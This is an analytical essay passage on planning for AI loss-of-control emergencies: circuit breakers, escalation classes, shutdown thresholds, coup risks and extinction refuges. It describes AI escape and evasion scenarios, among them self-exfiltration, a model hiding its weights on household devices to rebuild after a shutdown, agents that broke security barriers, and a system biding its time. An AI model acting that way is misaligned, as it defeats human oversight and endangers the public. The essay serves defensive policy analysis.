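Gruetzemacher first separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Emergency plans are useless in the second kind of case, so he wants engineers to make such cases rarer. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless a system run by people regularly sends them a coded authorisation. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that cannot be bypassed over a network, and restarting them could require two people on site. The hope is that even a system far cleverer than any person cannot get around certain physical and mathematical limits.

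He then divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which require no such intent. In an accidental case, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. Or a country might come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not agree to switch it off.

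For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. Circuit breakers work because the trouble comes from the connections between systems and stops once the systems are disconnected. Operators can then investigate and reconnect them fairly quickly. If the breaker is damaged, the systems should disconnect by default.

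An adversary might learn where the threshold is and stay just below it, or wait for operators to reset the breaker. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to respond with a series of increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a higher level of government. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He takes the idea from the "escalation ladders" of Cold War nuclear strategists, who used them partly to signal resolve to an enemy. His version is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and settle who must approve it.

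Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with each other and broke through security barriers, which looks adversarial, but they were trying to do well on a test. Responders who mistake an adversary for an accident could reconnect it within the hour, while the opposite mistake could keep networks down for weeks because of an ordinary fault. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important and that his framework does not explain how to do it.

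He also considers how deeply a system is embedded in the infrastructure people depend on. A very capable system that has just escaped may be easier to stop than a much weaker one with thousands of copies, because for a short time it still relies on a few identifiable computers. He calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". A swarm of simple agents spread over phones and home computers would not have one.

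### Three classes of response

The framework grades responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Extent | For accidents | For adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency orders to shut down AI systems, dividing up national networks, control of computing power | Cutting networks, denying computing power, action with other countries |
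| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

The July attack needed only a Class 0 response. Gruetzemacher expects the step up to Class 1 to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many, and closing two or three would achieve little. Class 1 measures also depend on the authorities being able to reach the computers the system is using. They might be able to close a large data centre by telephoning its owner, but they could not shut down a million infected laptops this way.

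A Class 2 response would be a catastrophe in its own right. Gruetzemacher says officials should have extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level before ordering one. He mostly rules out automatic triggers, because a false alarm would do so much damage. But he concedes that strong evidence may not arrive quickly. He thinks the people who run the infrastructure may need a protocol for shutting it down without further orders if officials cannot contact them.

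This resembles the logic of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, and has a similar weakness, because a telecommunications fault like the one of 13 November 2026 could also cut the lines. Perimeter at least monitored for signs of nuclear explosions too, but the equivalent sign for an AI system is not obvious.

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials move to Class 1 only when the incident is about as harmful as Class 1 measures would be, and likewise for Class 2. That is sensible, but much of the harm may not have happened yet when they have to decide.

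### Removing the threat and recovering

Containment stops the damage from growing but may leave the AI system intact, so the damage could resume when operators restore the power and networks. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, neutralisation, before anyone lifts the restrictions. After an accident, this may be as simple as disabling whatever allowed the systems to trigger one another. He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" and keeping them there until engineers have checked them.

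Neutralising an adversary could be much harder. He imagines a system that prepares for a shutdown by splitting up its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hiding the pieces on thousands of household devices. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when it finds reports that the emergency is ending. The model now has information about how the first attempt failed. He admits that the model might run very slowly and that the system would first need access to a huge number of devices.

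Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, has proposed fighting a rogue AI system with other AI programs. One would hunt the system. Others, which he calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power it needs. Gruetzemacher thinks these programs would be more useful for neutralising a rogue system than for containing it, because they cannot immediately cut off what it depends on. He also warns that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which could leave a government with a second dangerous system.

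The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

British planners could stock the Corsham bunker for 30 days because they expected a short war. Planners for an AI emergency have no similar basis for choosing a number. A hidden system can stay inactive for longer than a population can manage without reliable power or deliveries. The longer it takes to neutralise the system, the more harm the shutdown does, so stores of food and medicine would partly determine how thoroughly engineers could search.

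During recovery, Gruetzemacher would prioritize governance, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains. He would judge a recovery partly by its speed, but would also consider it inadequate if it restored services and left power concentrated in too few hands.

### Making a shutdown easier to order

Gruetzemacher's most useful argument is that preparing society for a shutdown makes leaders readier to order one. A president who expects a shutdown to cause mass hunger will probably hesitate, perhaps until it is too late. The order is much less frightening if the country has reserves of food and medicine and backup power for hospitals. This applies only to the escalating measures, since a circuit breaker trips without anyone's decision.

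The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a shutdown costs society S, the catastrophe it is meant to prevent costs L, and the shutdown works with probability q. Officials put the probability that the threat is real at p. If they do nothing, they should expect to lose pL. If they order the shutdown, they pay S for certain, and they still lose L if the threat is real and the shutdown fails. Their expected loss is then S + p(1 − q)L. The shutdown is worth ordering when this is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

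p > S/(qL)

Let L be 100 and q be 0.8. If the shutdown costs 40, the threshold is 40/(0.8 × 100), or 50%, so officials should order it only when they think the threat is more likely than not to be real. If preparation cuts the cost to 10, the threshold falls to 12.5%. The second row of the table shows what happens if the system has time to spread and the shutdown becomes half as likely to work.

| Chance that the shutdown works | Threshold if it costs 40 | Threshold if it costs 10 |
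|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 25% |

With such a delay, the shutdown is no longer worth ordering in the unprepared country even if the threat is certain, while in the prepared country it is still worth ordering if the chance of the threat being real is one in four.

The sum treats the decision as a single choice, although officials could start with a smaller measure or wait for better evidence. It also treats cost and effectiveness as separate, although a cheaper measure, such as closing one data centre, is also less likely to work. It leaves out the risk that an adversary might respond to a failed shutdown by doing something worse, and the cost of the stores and generators that reduce S, which have to be paid for even if nobody ever needs them.

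If officials order a shutdown whenever the probability of catastrophe reaches 12.5%, and their estimates are accurate, a shutdown ordered right at the threshold will be unnecessary seven times out of eight. After one or two false alarms, power companies might be slow to obey the next order. A leader who ordered a shutdown would also have to answer for the people who died in it, while nobody could prove that the catastrophe would have happened.

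The formula also becomes hard to use when the possible loss is extinction. If the loss L is 10,000 instead of 100, even the unprepared country should shut down its infrastructure at a probability of 0.5%. No one can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so the result would depend almost entirely on who made the estimate.

None of this undermines Gruetzemacher's basic point, because a cheaper shutdown is easier to justify on almost any assumptions. He also claims that preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take control, which is more speculative. Deterrence would work only if the system knew about the preparations and would rather wait than try and fail. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks.

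He also doubts that governments would prepare well. The public does not know how good its government's plans for a national loss of food or power are, and he suggests scepticism given the record of continuity-of-government planning, citing Graff's *Raven Rock*. The Cold War evidence supports this comparison more strongly than his single sentence on it suggests. The American government built headquarters for its officials, but Congress funded only a small part of the sheltering planned for the public. Surviving an AI shutdown would depend mostly on preparations to protect the public.

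A fallout shelter is of little use without a nuclear war, but emergency food and backup generators stockpiled for an AI catastrophe would also help in earthquakes and ordinary blackouts. Governments could therefore justify these supplies to voters without convincing anyone that AI is dangerous.

### Deciding in advance when to act

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a warning. Governments had no shared view of which abilities or warning signs mattered, and they relied heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring.

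Somani and colleagues recommend a common definition, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and regular drills at AI companies. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The July attack supports much of this. OpenAI has since adopted its own threshold, the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but it applies only within that company.

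Stix and colleagues worry that a vague definition of loss of control would lead to "crying wolf" over minor faults and make people sceptical of the real danger. They still want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. They argue that even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control over systems with enough access and permissions.

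Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose setting thresholds much earlier. A developer would announce which dangerous abilities it will test for, how capable a model must be to cause concern, and what safeguards it will then apply. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need stronger security before release. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes.

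China could add these policies to its existing general emergency system. Its law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, a technical committee issued guidelines for AI services that define four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that China's current rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, and that its measures for preventing a catastrophe are underdeveloped.

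Their proposal would cover the first two phases of the Chinese system. A company could use it to decide when a model had become too dangerous to release without more protection, but an official could not use it to decide when to close a data centre, because it is based on what a model can do, not on what the model is doing. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was both a commercial product and one of the models in the July attack. Prevention is usually a better investment than emergency planning, but both are needed.

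Zhang and colleagues describe reporting rules that apply closer to the moment of crisis. California requires developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines are all far shorter than OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion, but they are still long for an incident that could spread in hours. The rules also cover only notifying the government, not how it should respond.

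International agreements take even longer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, recommends drafting them before a crisis so that governments can adopt them when the political mood changes. Its main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. American-led negotiators had a draft ready years before enough countries were willing to agree to it.

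Chatham House says that countries should settle the scope and main obligations of an AI agreement in advance, and leave some parts adjustable to fit the crisis. They could also agree on "red lines", such as an AI system helping to design a biological weapon, that would trigger particular procedures. At home, governments would have emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions. These would let officials quickly demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, subject to court review.

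The Kigali Amendment is a good precedent for reaching agreement faster after a shock, but a weak one for stopping an AI system. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, so negotiators had time to wait for the right moment. Chatham House recognises this difference. It mainly wants to improve the rules that governments adopt after an AI crisis, and it leaves the response in the first hours to technical experts, direct lines between governments, and off switches that developers have already built.

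Even with automatic emergency powers, somebody has to judge whether the trigger condition has occurred. In the July attack, the evidence was in OpenAI's files, so an automatic rule would have done nothing until the company found and reported it.

### What governments have set up

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for the channel beforehand.

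The channel could be valuable in a case like the July attack, when nobody knew for several days whose agents were responsible. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the agreement will define an "incident" and "who sits at each end".

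In November the channel was still being set up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were creating a direct line to promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

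Even a working hotline might go unanswered. Beijing suspended one with the United States in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says they have made limited use of it since. Either side can cut off a hotline to show displeasure, so it is least dependable when relations are bad, which is also when an AI incident would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

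In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates for safety measures, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed an internal safety-monitoring team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will introduce controls to stop its models from getting into other computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

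These measures aim to prevent an escape, and they address the kind of failure that led to the July attack. An outside auditor might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board. But the milestones CNA lists include no procedure for stopping a system that has already spread to another company, and no penalty for missing a deadline.

The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the government's own planning. Trump announced it in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its tasks include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

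The Force had adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *Exclusive: White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government. The report is due in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on when the 120 days began.

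Clayton has the advantage of overseeing the agencies most likely to learn of a foreign incident, and he once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market and has rules for halting trading. But he must also help to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with that duty might hesitate to recommend closing American data centres on uncertain evidence, particularly if he thought China would keep its own running.

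The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the task force will coordinate investigations and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its stated targets are foreign governments, criminal organisations, and people or companies that misuse AI. Those targets make sense for prosecutors, but they don't clearly cover an incident like the July attack, in which nobody told the agents to break in.

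The American government now has people to call in an AI emergency, but it appears not to have said publicly who may order a private data centre to close, or on what evidence. The planners of 1960 likewise had headquarters ready but no agreement on what senior officials would have to decide there.

### Emergency powers and the risk of a coup

Any plan strong enough to stop a runaway AI system might also help a leader who wanted to stay in power illegally. Shutting down networks to stop the system would also silence journalists and opposition politicians. The evidence for the emergency might be secret, or so technical that few people could challenge it. Because Gruetzemacher's escalating measures stay in place until somebody verifies the threat has gone, a dishonest government could prolong them by saying it was still checking.

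Using AI systems to do the work of officials would make this worse. A leader who seizes power normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse an illegal order, leak it or carry it out slowly. If AI systems could draft the orders, monitor the opposition and run the departments, a leader might need only a few loyal people and control of the right data centre.

One official's doubts can make a large difference, as when an air-defence commander held back the shoot-down order on 11 September 2001. An AI system might have relayed the order in a second. That would have helped against a hijacked plane, but it could also have led pilots to shoot down a medical helicopter that officials mistook for a hijacked plane.

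There are good replies to part of this objection. A power to switch AI systems off is much less useful to a usurper than a power to command them, and a general shutdown would also disable his own AI staff. Having no plan is dangerous too, because a frightened president without a narrower option might turn to martial law, as Eisenhower reportedly did in the 1955 drill. And a leader determined to break the law may not need an emergency plan to do it.

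These replies are much weaker if the government can exempt its own computers. Some exemptions are unavoidable, since hospitals and emergency services need networks and officials may need AI to fight the rogue system. But whoever chooses the exemptions decides who keeps AI when everyone else loses it. A legislature could reduce this danger by approving the list of exemptions in advance and having independent inspectors check what the exempt systems do.

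Time limits would also help, though they conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule that restrictions should last until the threat has gone. As a compromise, a shutdown order could expire after a week or two unless legislators or a court renewed it after hearing from technical experts who did not work for the president. Computers that engineers had not yet cleared could stay disconnected in the meantime. Members of Congress would need a way to meet without the networks, which is another reason to fix the old gaps in their continuity plans.

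Chatham House is right to want court review and transparency for emergency powers, but courts work slowly and a shutdown order might take effect in minutes. The most immediate safeguard would be to have people carry out the order. If closing or restarting a power station takes two engineers who have read the law and know who may invoke it, a usurper has to persuade both of them. The engineers could also block a lawful order, so they would need to rehearse with both genuine and forged orders.

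AI companies could provide another check by building models that refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can resist a government, but the government can also drop the company. A government planning a coup could look for a more compliant supplier, or run a model on its own servers with the safeguards removed. Countries such as Ukraine have sound reasons to run models themselves, but the supplier then loses the ability to refuse what they ask for.

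## Could anyone shelter from an extinction-level AI catastrophe?

An emergency shutdown is useful only while people can still stop an AI system. If they can't, the remaining hope is that some people survive somewhere until the danger passes. Governments built shelters for this purpose during the Cold War, but mainly for officials, and they expected the worst of the danger to pass within weeks. Humanity might need a very different kind of shelter, and people disagree about whether any shelter could work against a hostile AI system.

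### Officials, a state and a species

A shelter might save a country's officials, a working state or the human species.

Officials are the easiest to save. Each of Reagan's secret teams had 40 to 60 people, and the plan would have succeeded if one team could give lawful orders to the armed forces. A working state needs more staff and a population to govern. Britain's headquarters at Corsham had room for 4,000 people, but they could have done little if nobody outside was alive to receive food or follow instructions. The human species could survive without officials, but it would need men and women who can have children, and enough food to last until they can live outside.

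| What the shelter should save | Who must be inside | How long they must stay | What must survive outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | A few dozen leaders and staff | Days or weeks | Forces that will obey them |
| A working state | Hundreds or thousands of staff | About a month, in the Corsham plan | A population, farms and some industry |
| The species | From about 100 people to a few thousand, depending on the estimate | Until the surface is safe | Land where people can grow or find food |

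A shelter designed for officials may not help the species survive. Beckstead (2015) points out in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that the American government first built Mount Weather as an all-male facility. The men inside could have kept a lawful government going for a while, but they could not have produced another generation. Nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days, but American crews were also all male during the Cold War.

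A shelter that prevented extinction might still not prevent an existential catastrophe. If 500 people survived underground, they might emerge into a world that an AI system controlled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even without extinction.

### What a refuge would need

Researchers use the word "refuge" for a place designed to survive a global catastrophe and help people recover from it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Beckstead quotes a supporting argument by Jason Matheny, who cited genetic studies suggesting that fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. Matheny accepted that 100 people would take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth.

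People sheltering from an AI catastrophe would need far more food than most shelters hold. Beckstead reports that Switzerland's communal bunkers stored enough food for four and a half months. Vivos, an American company, planned private shelters with a year's food and a store of frozen sperm and eggs. Another company, Radius Engineering, advertised shelters that could support people for up to five years.

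A refuge that produced its own food could last longer. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes that a refuge would ideally be completely isolated from the Earth's surface, and could be underground, underwater or in space. Its inhabitants could grow plants, which would also freshen the air, or make food chemically, which uses less energy but might taste worse. An underground refuge would also have to send its waste heat to the surface or into rock, groundwater or a glacier.

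The inhabitants would need to know how to hunt, forage or farm for their own food, which a Cabinet secretary and a team of radio operators generally wouldn't. Hanson points out that 100 people can't run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, so he suggests filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers.

Baum and colleagues want people to live in the refuge continuously, because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will happen. The military solved its warning problem similarly at Raven Rock, where staffs took turns on duty inside. But planners of a refuge for the species would have to persuade whole families to spend years there, so Baum and colleagues list pleasantness as a design requirement. They also want the refuge to be secret, to protect it from desperate people outside.

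Beckstead is sceptical of refuges. A refuge is valuable only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not. In many disasters, enough people would survive elsewhere to make the refuge unnecessary. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation, for example, and farmers and survivalists have many of the skills that a refuge would try to preserve.

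Beckstead thinks the best argument for refuges is that they could keep a well-supplied group together. Suppose a pandemic killed 99.99 per cent of people. About 800,000 would survive worldwide, but a town of 20,000 would have only two survivors, who might never find anyone else. A refuge of 200 people with seeds, tools and a plan could start work immediately. Still, he expects that governments could reduce the danger more by preventing pandemics and nuclear war or by preparing to expand food production in an emergency.

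### A cause that doesn't stop

Survivors of a nuclear war can wait in shelters, because the two sides eventually run out of weapons or stop firing, and fallout becomes less radioactive with time. A hostile AI system more capable than people might not stop attacking. It could search for shelters, block their air supplies, or still control the surface when the food ran out. Beckstead puts runaway AI in his "overkill" category, alongside an alien invasion, because such a powerful force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

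Self-sufficiency would help keep a refuge's inhabitants fed, but it would not stop an AI system from finding them. Suppose, for illustration, that the system has a 5 per cent chance of finding the refuge each year. The refuge's chance of staying hidden for *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 per cent after 20 years and less than 1 per cent after a century. Better hiding might reduce the yearly risk to 1 per cent. The refuge would then have a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden for a century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden for 500 years. To hide indefinitely, the inhabitants would need the yearly risk to keep falling towards zero, as it might if the system stopped looking.

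Hiding would also be hard. An underground settlement gives off heat, and its construction would be as difficult to conceal as Raven Rock's was. An AI system could search old satellite images and company records.

In the most pessimistic version of the argument, an AI wouldn't need to search for survivors to kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Hiscott's (2025) summary, they expect people to lose control of a superhuman AI by default. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side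 effect".

A superintelligent AI would have no more interest in a bunker than a mining company has in an anthill. It would destroy the bunker when it needed the rock, or its factories would kill the occupants by making the air or temperature unsurvivable. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to what someone might say on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison.

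Their conclusion depends on several assumptions. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book does not settle: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If a misaligned system would not succeed, a refuge could still be worth having.

An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humanity could lose power and die out either gradually or in a sudden takeover. If it happened gradually, there might never be a day when it made sense to close the refuge door.

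Despite these objections, the prominent AI developer Ilya Sutskever had planned a bunker for when machines became smarter than people, according to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). A bunker could make sense against riots or a war between countries over the technology, but much less so against a superhuman machine trying to kill the people inside.

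### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The main reply is that extinction is very hard to cause. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. A Greenland fishing village and a farm in the Andes share few weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

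*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examines whether an AI system could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

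Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and resulting cold. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave far more people than necessary. To leave only 4,000 alive, it would have to kill all but one person in every two million. The team nevertheless concluded that someone could probably design a combination of diseases with nearly 100 per cent lethality. An AI system could spread them quickly around the world, but it would then need another way to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

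Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause this, an AI system would have to get the gases manufactured without anyone stopping it.

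People in a sealed refuge could outlast a disease if it died out along with its victims, but no stockpile would last as long as a gas that stays in the air for centuries. Such a gas therefore presents the same problem as a hostile AI system, even if the system that released it has stopped working.

Vermeer's team thought an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- an objective of causing extinction;
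- control of the necessary weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people, so that it could finish off the survivors.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing, but thought somebody could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps by accident. The study is therefore less reassuring than its description of extinction as "very hard" might suggest.

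The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, criticises the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asks why an advanced system would limit itself to the three methods the team examined. It also argues that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, with around nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

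The Observatory is right that the study's calculations apply better to a sudden attack than to a slow one. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the first item on the RAND list, because a system that used up the Earth's resources could kill everyone without having that as its objective. But the Rotterdam comparison is imperfect, because the Germans already had an army in the country and the Dutch could expect most people to survive if they surrendered. An AI system would need some way to enforce its orders, and people who expected it to kill them all eventually would have much less reason to surrender.

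### Limits that apply to any system

Another reply is that physical and mathematical limits constrain even a superintelligent system. For example, it can't guess a long enough random password in a reasonable time. Researchers at RAND, including Vermeer, have suggested building security around such limits. According to Gruetzemacher, the aim is to close off reliable methods of attack, so that the system has to try something that might fail or expose it, such as persuading a person.

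Gruetzemacher wants to use this approach to turn "impossible" recoveries into "extremely costly" ones. Experts would list every scenario in which people could never regain control, identify what each depends on, and remove those dependencies, starting with the easiest. If a scenario required an AI system to order dangerous genetic material, for example, governments could monitor the equipment that makes it. He also suggests regulating atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would build objects atom by atom and appears in several takeover scenarios.

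People inside and outside refuges would be better off if a hostile AI system had no robots or power supply of its own. Such a system would have trouble digging people out of a bunker. If survivors could eventually shut it down, the food in a refuge would only need to last until then.

The proposal has serious gaps. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems secure today would also withstand a superintelligent attacker, which is close to what he needs to show. Nobody can be sure that a list of scenarios is complete, and a system might use a weakness that its designers never thought of. He acknowledges that many of the measures would achieve little unless adopted worldwide, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

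Still, his approach can be useful without being perfect. A lock that delays an AI system by a month gives engineers another month to find the system. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superhuman system would wait until it had a way around every lock before showing hostility. This is a reasonable objection, but waiting also gives people more time to discover what the system is doing or replace it.

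### How often a refuge would help

How much a refuge helps depends on whether the cause of the catastrophe stops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refuge has five years of supplies and there are 100 different AI catastrophes, each severe enough to kill nearly everyone outside specially built shelters. In 30 of them, the cause stops within five years. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a disease that later dies out. In the other 70, the cause continues because a hostile system is still operating or a long-lasting gas has ruined the climate.

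| | Cause stops within five years | Cause continues |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 30 | 70 |
| Enough people survive in remote places to recover without the refuge | 20 | 0 |
| The refuge could make the difference | 10 | 0 |
| The refuge does make the difference, if it works half the time | 5 | 0 |

The refuge therefore saves humanity in five cases out of 100. Better doors, doctors and air filters could raise this to ten at most, because they can't help anyone after the supplies run out.

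Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares might think that the cause would stop in only three of the 100 cases. With the other proportions unchanged, the refuge would then make the difference in one of every 200 catastrophes. For someone who expected the cause to stop in 90 cases, it would make the difference in 15 of every 100. Their estimates of the refuge's value would differ by a factor of 30 even if they agreed about everything inside it.

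A refuge that grew its own food could also help in some of the 70 remaining cases. Its inhabitants might outlast a ruined climate if their equipment kept working for centuries. But they would face the yearly risk of discovery calculated earlier if an AI system were still active.

Nobody knows in what share of AI catastrophes the cause would stop in time for survivors to come out of shelter. Published estimates of AI risk wouldn't supply that figure even if they were accurate, because they cover only how likely a catastrophe is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of an AI catastrophe as high as 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.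 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 per cent but calls any such figure "a wild guess". People who give these numbers also mean different things by catastrophe.

Supplies would be more reliably useful during an emergency shutdown, because the people who ordered the shutdown could also end it. Ordinary warehouses near cities would help far more people during a shutdown than a secret refuge would.

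### Who governs the survivors

If a refuge worked, it would matter who was in charge when people came out. Haydn Belfield discusses recovery in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a book about societies that collapsed or survived disasters. Gruetzemacher cites him for the claim that how well a society recovers affects the risk of a later existential catastrophe, and mentions restoring democratic government and preserving reliable knowledge as two parts of a good recovery.

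Both could matter after an AI catastrophe. Survivors who rebuilt industry would have to decide whether to build advanced AI again. A government that had to answer to them might keep an honest record of what went wrong and let people argue about it. A dictator who controlled the only food store might hide his own part in the disaster, then restart the same research to gain an advantage over rival groups. If that research caused a second catastrophe, the refuge would only have postponed extinction.

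Shelters for officials have some value to the species because a surviving government could connect scattered groups, share out food and settle disputes before they turned into fighting. But it matters which officials survive. Reagan's planners thought it would be easier to govern without Congress, but a bunker with only a president, his aides and some generals would be a poor basis for restoring democracy. It would be better to shelter legislators and judges too, and to give several separate groups copies of the law and technical records.

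None of this would matter if a hostile AI system still controlled the surface. Even if the survivors held a free election underground, they might have nothing to decide except how to divide the remaining food.

### Whether an AI system could outlast its human support

The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI system could keep operating after the people who support it had died or stopped cooperating. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and chip factories need materials from all over the world. People still do most of the work of supplying and maintaining these facilities. A system that killed these workers before it could replace them would soon fail, and people in a refuge with a few years of food might outlast it.

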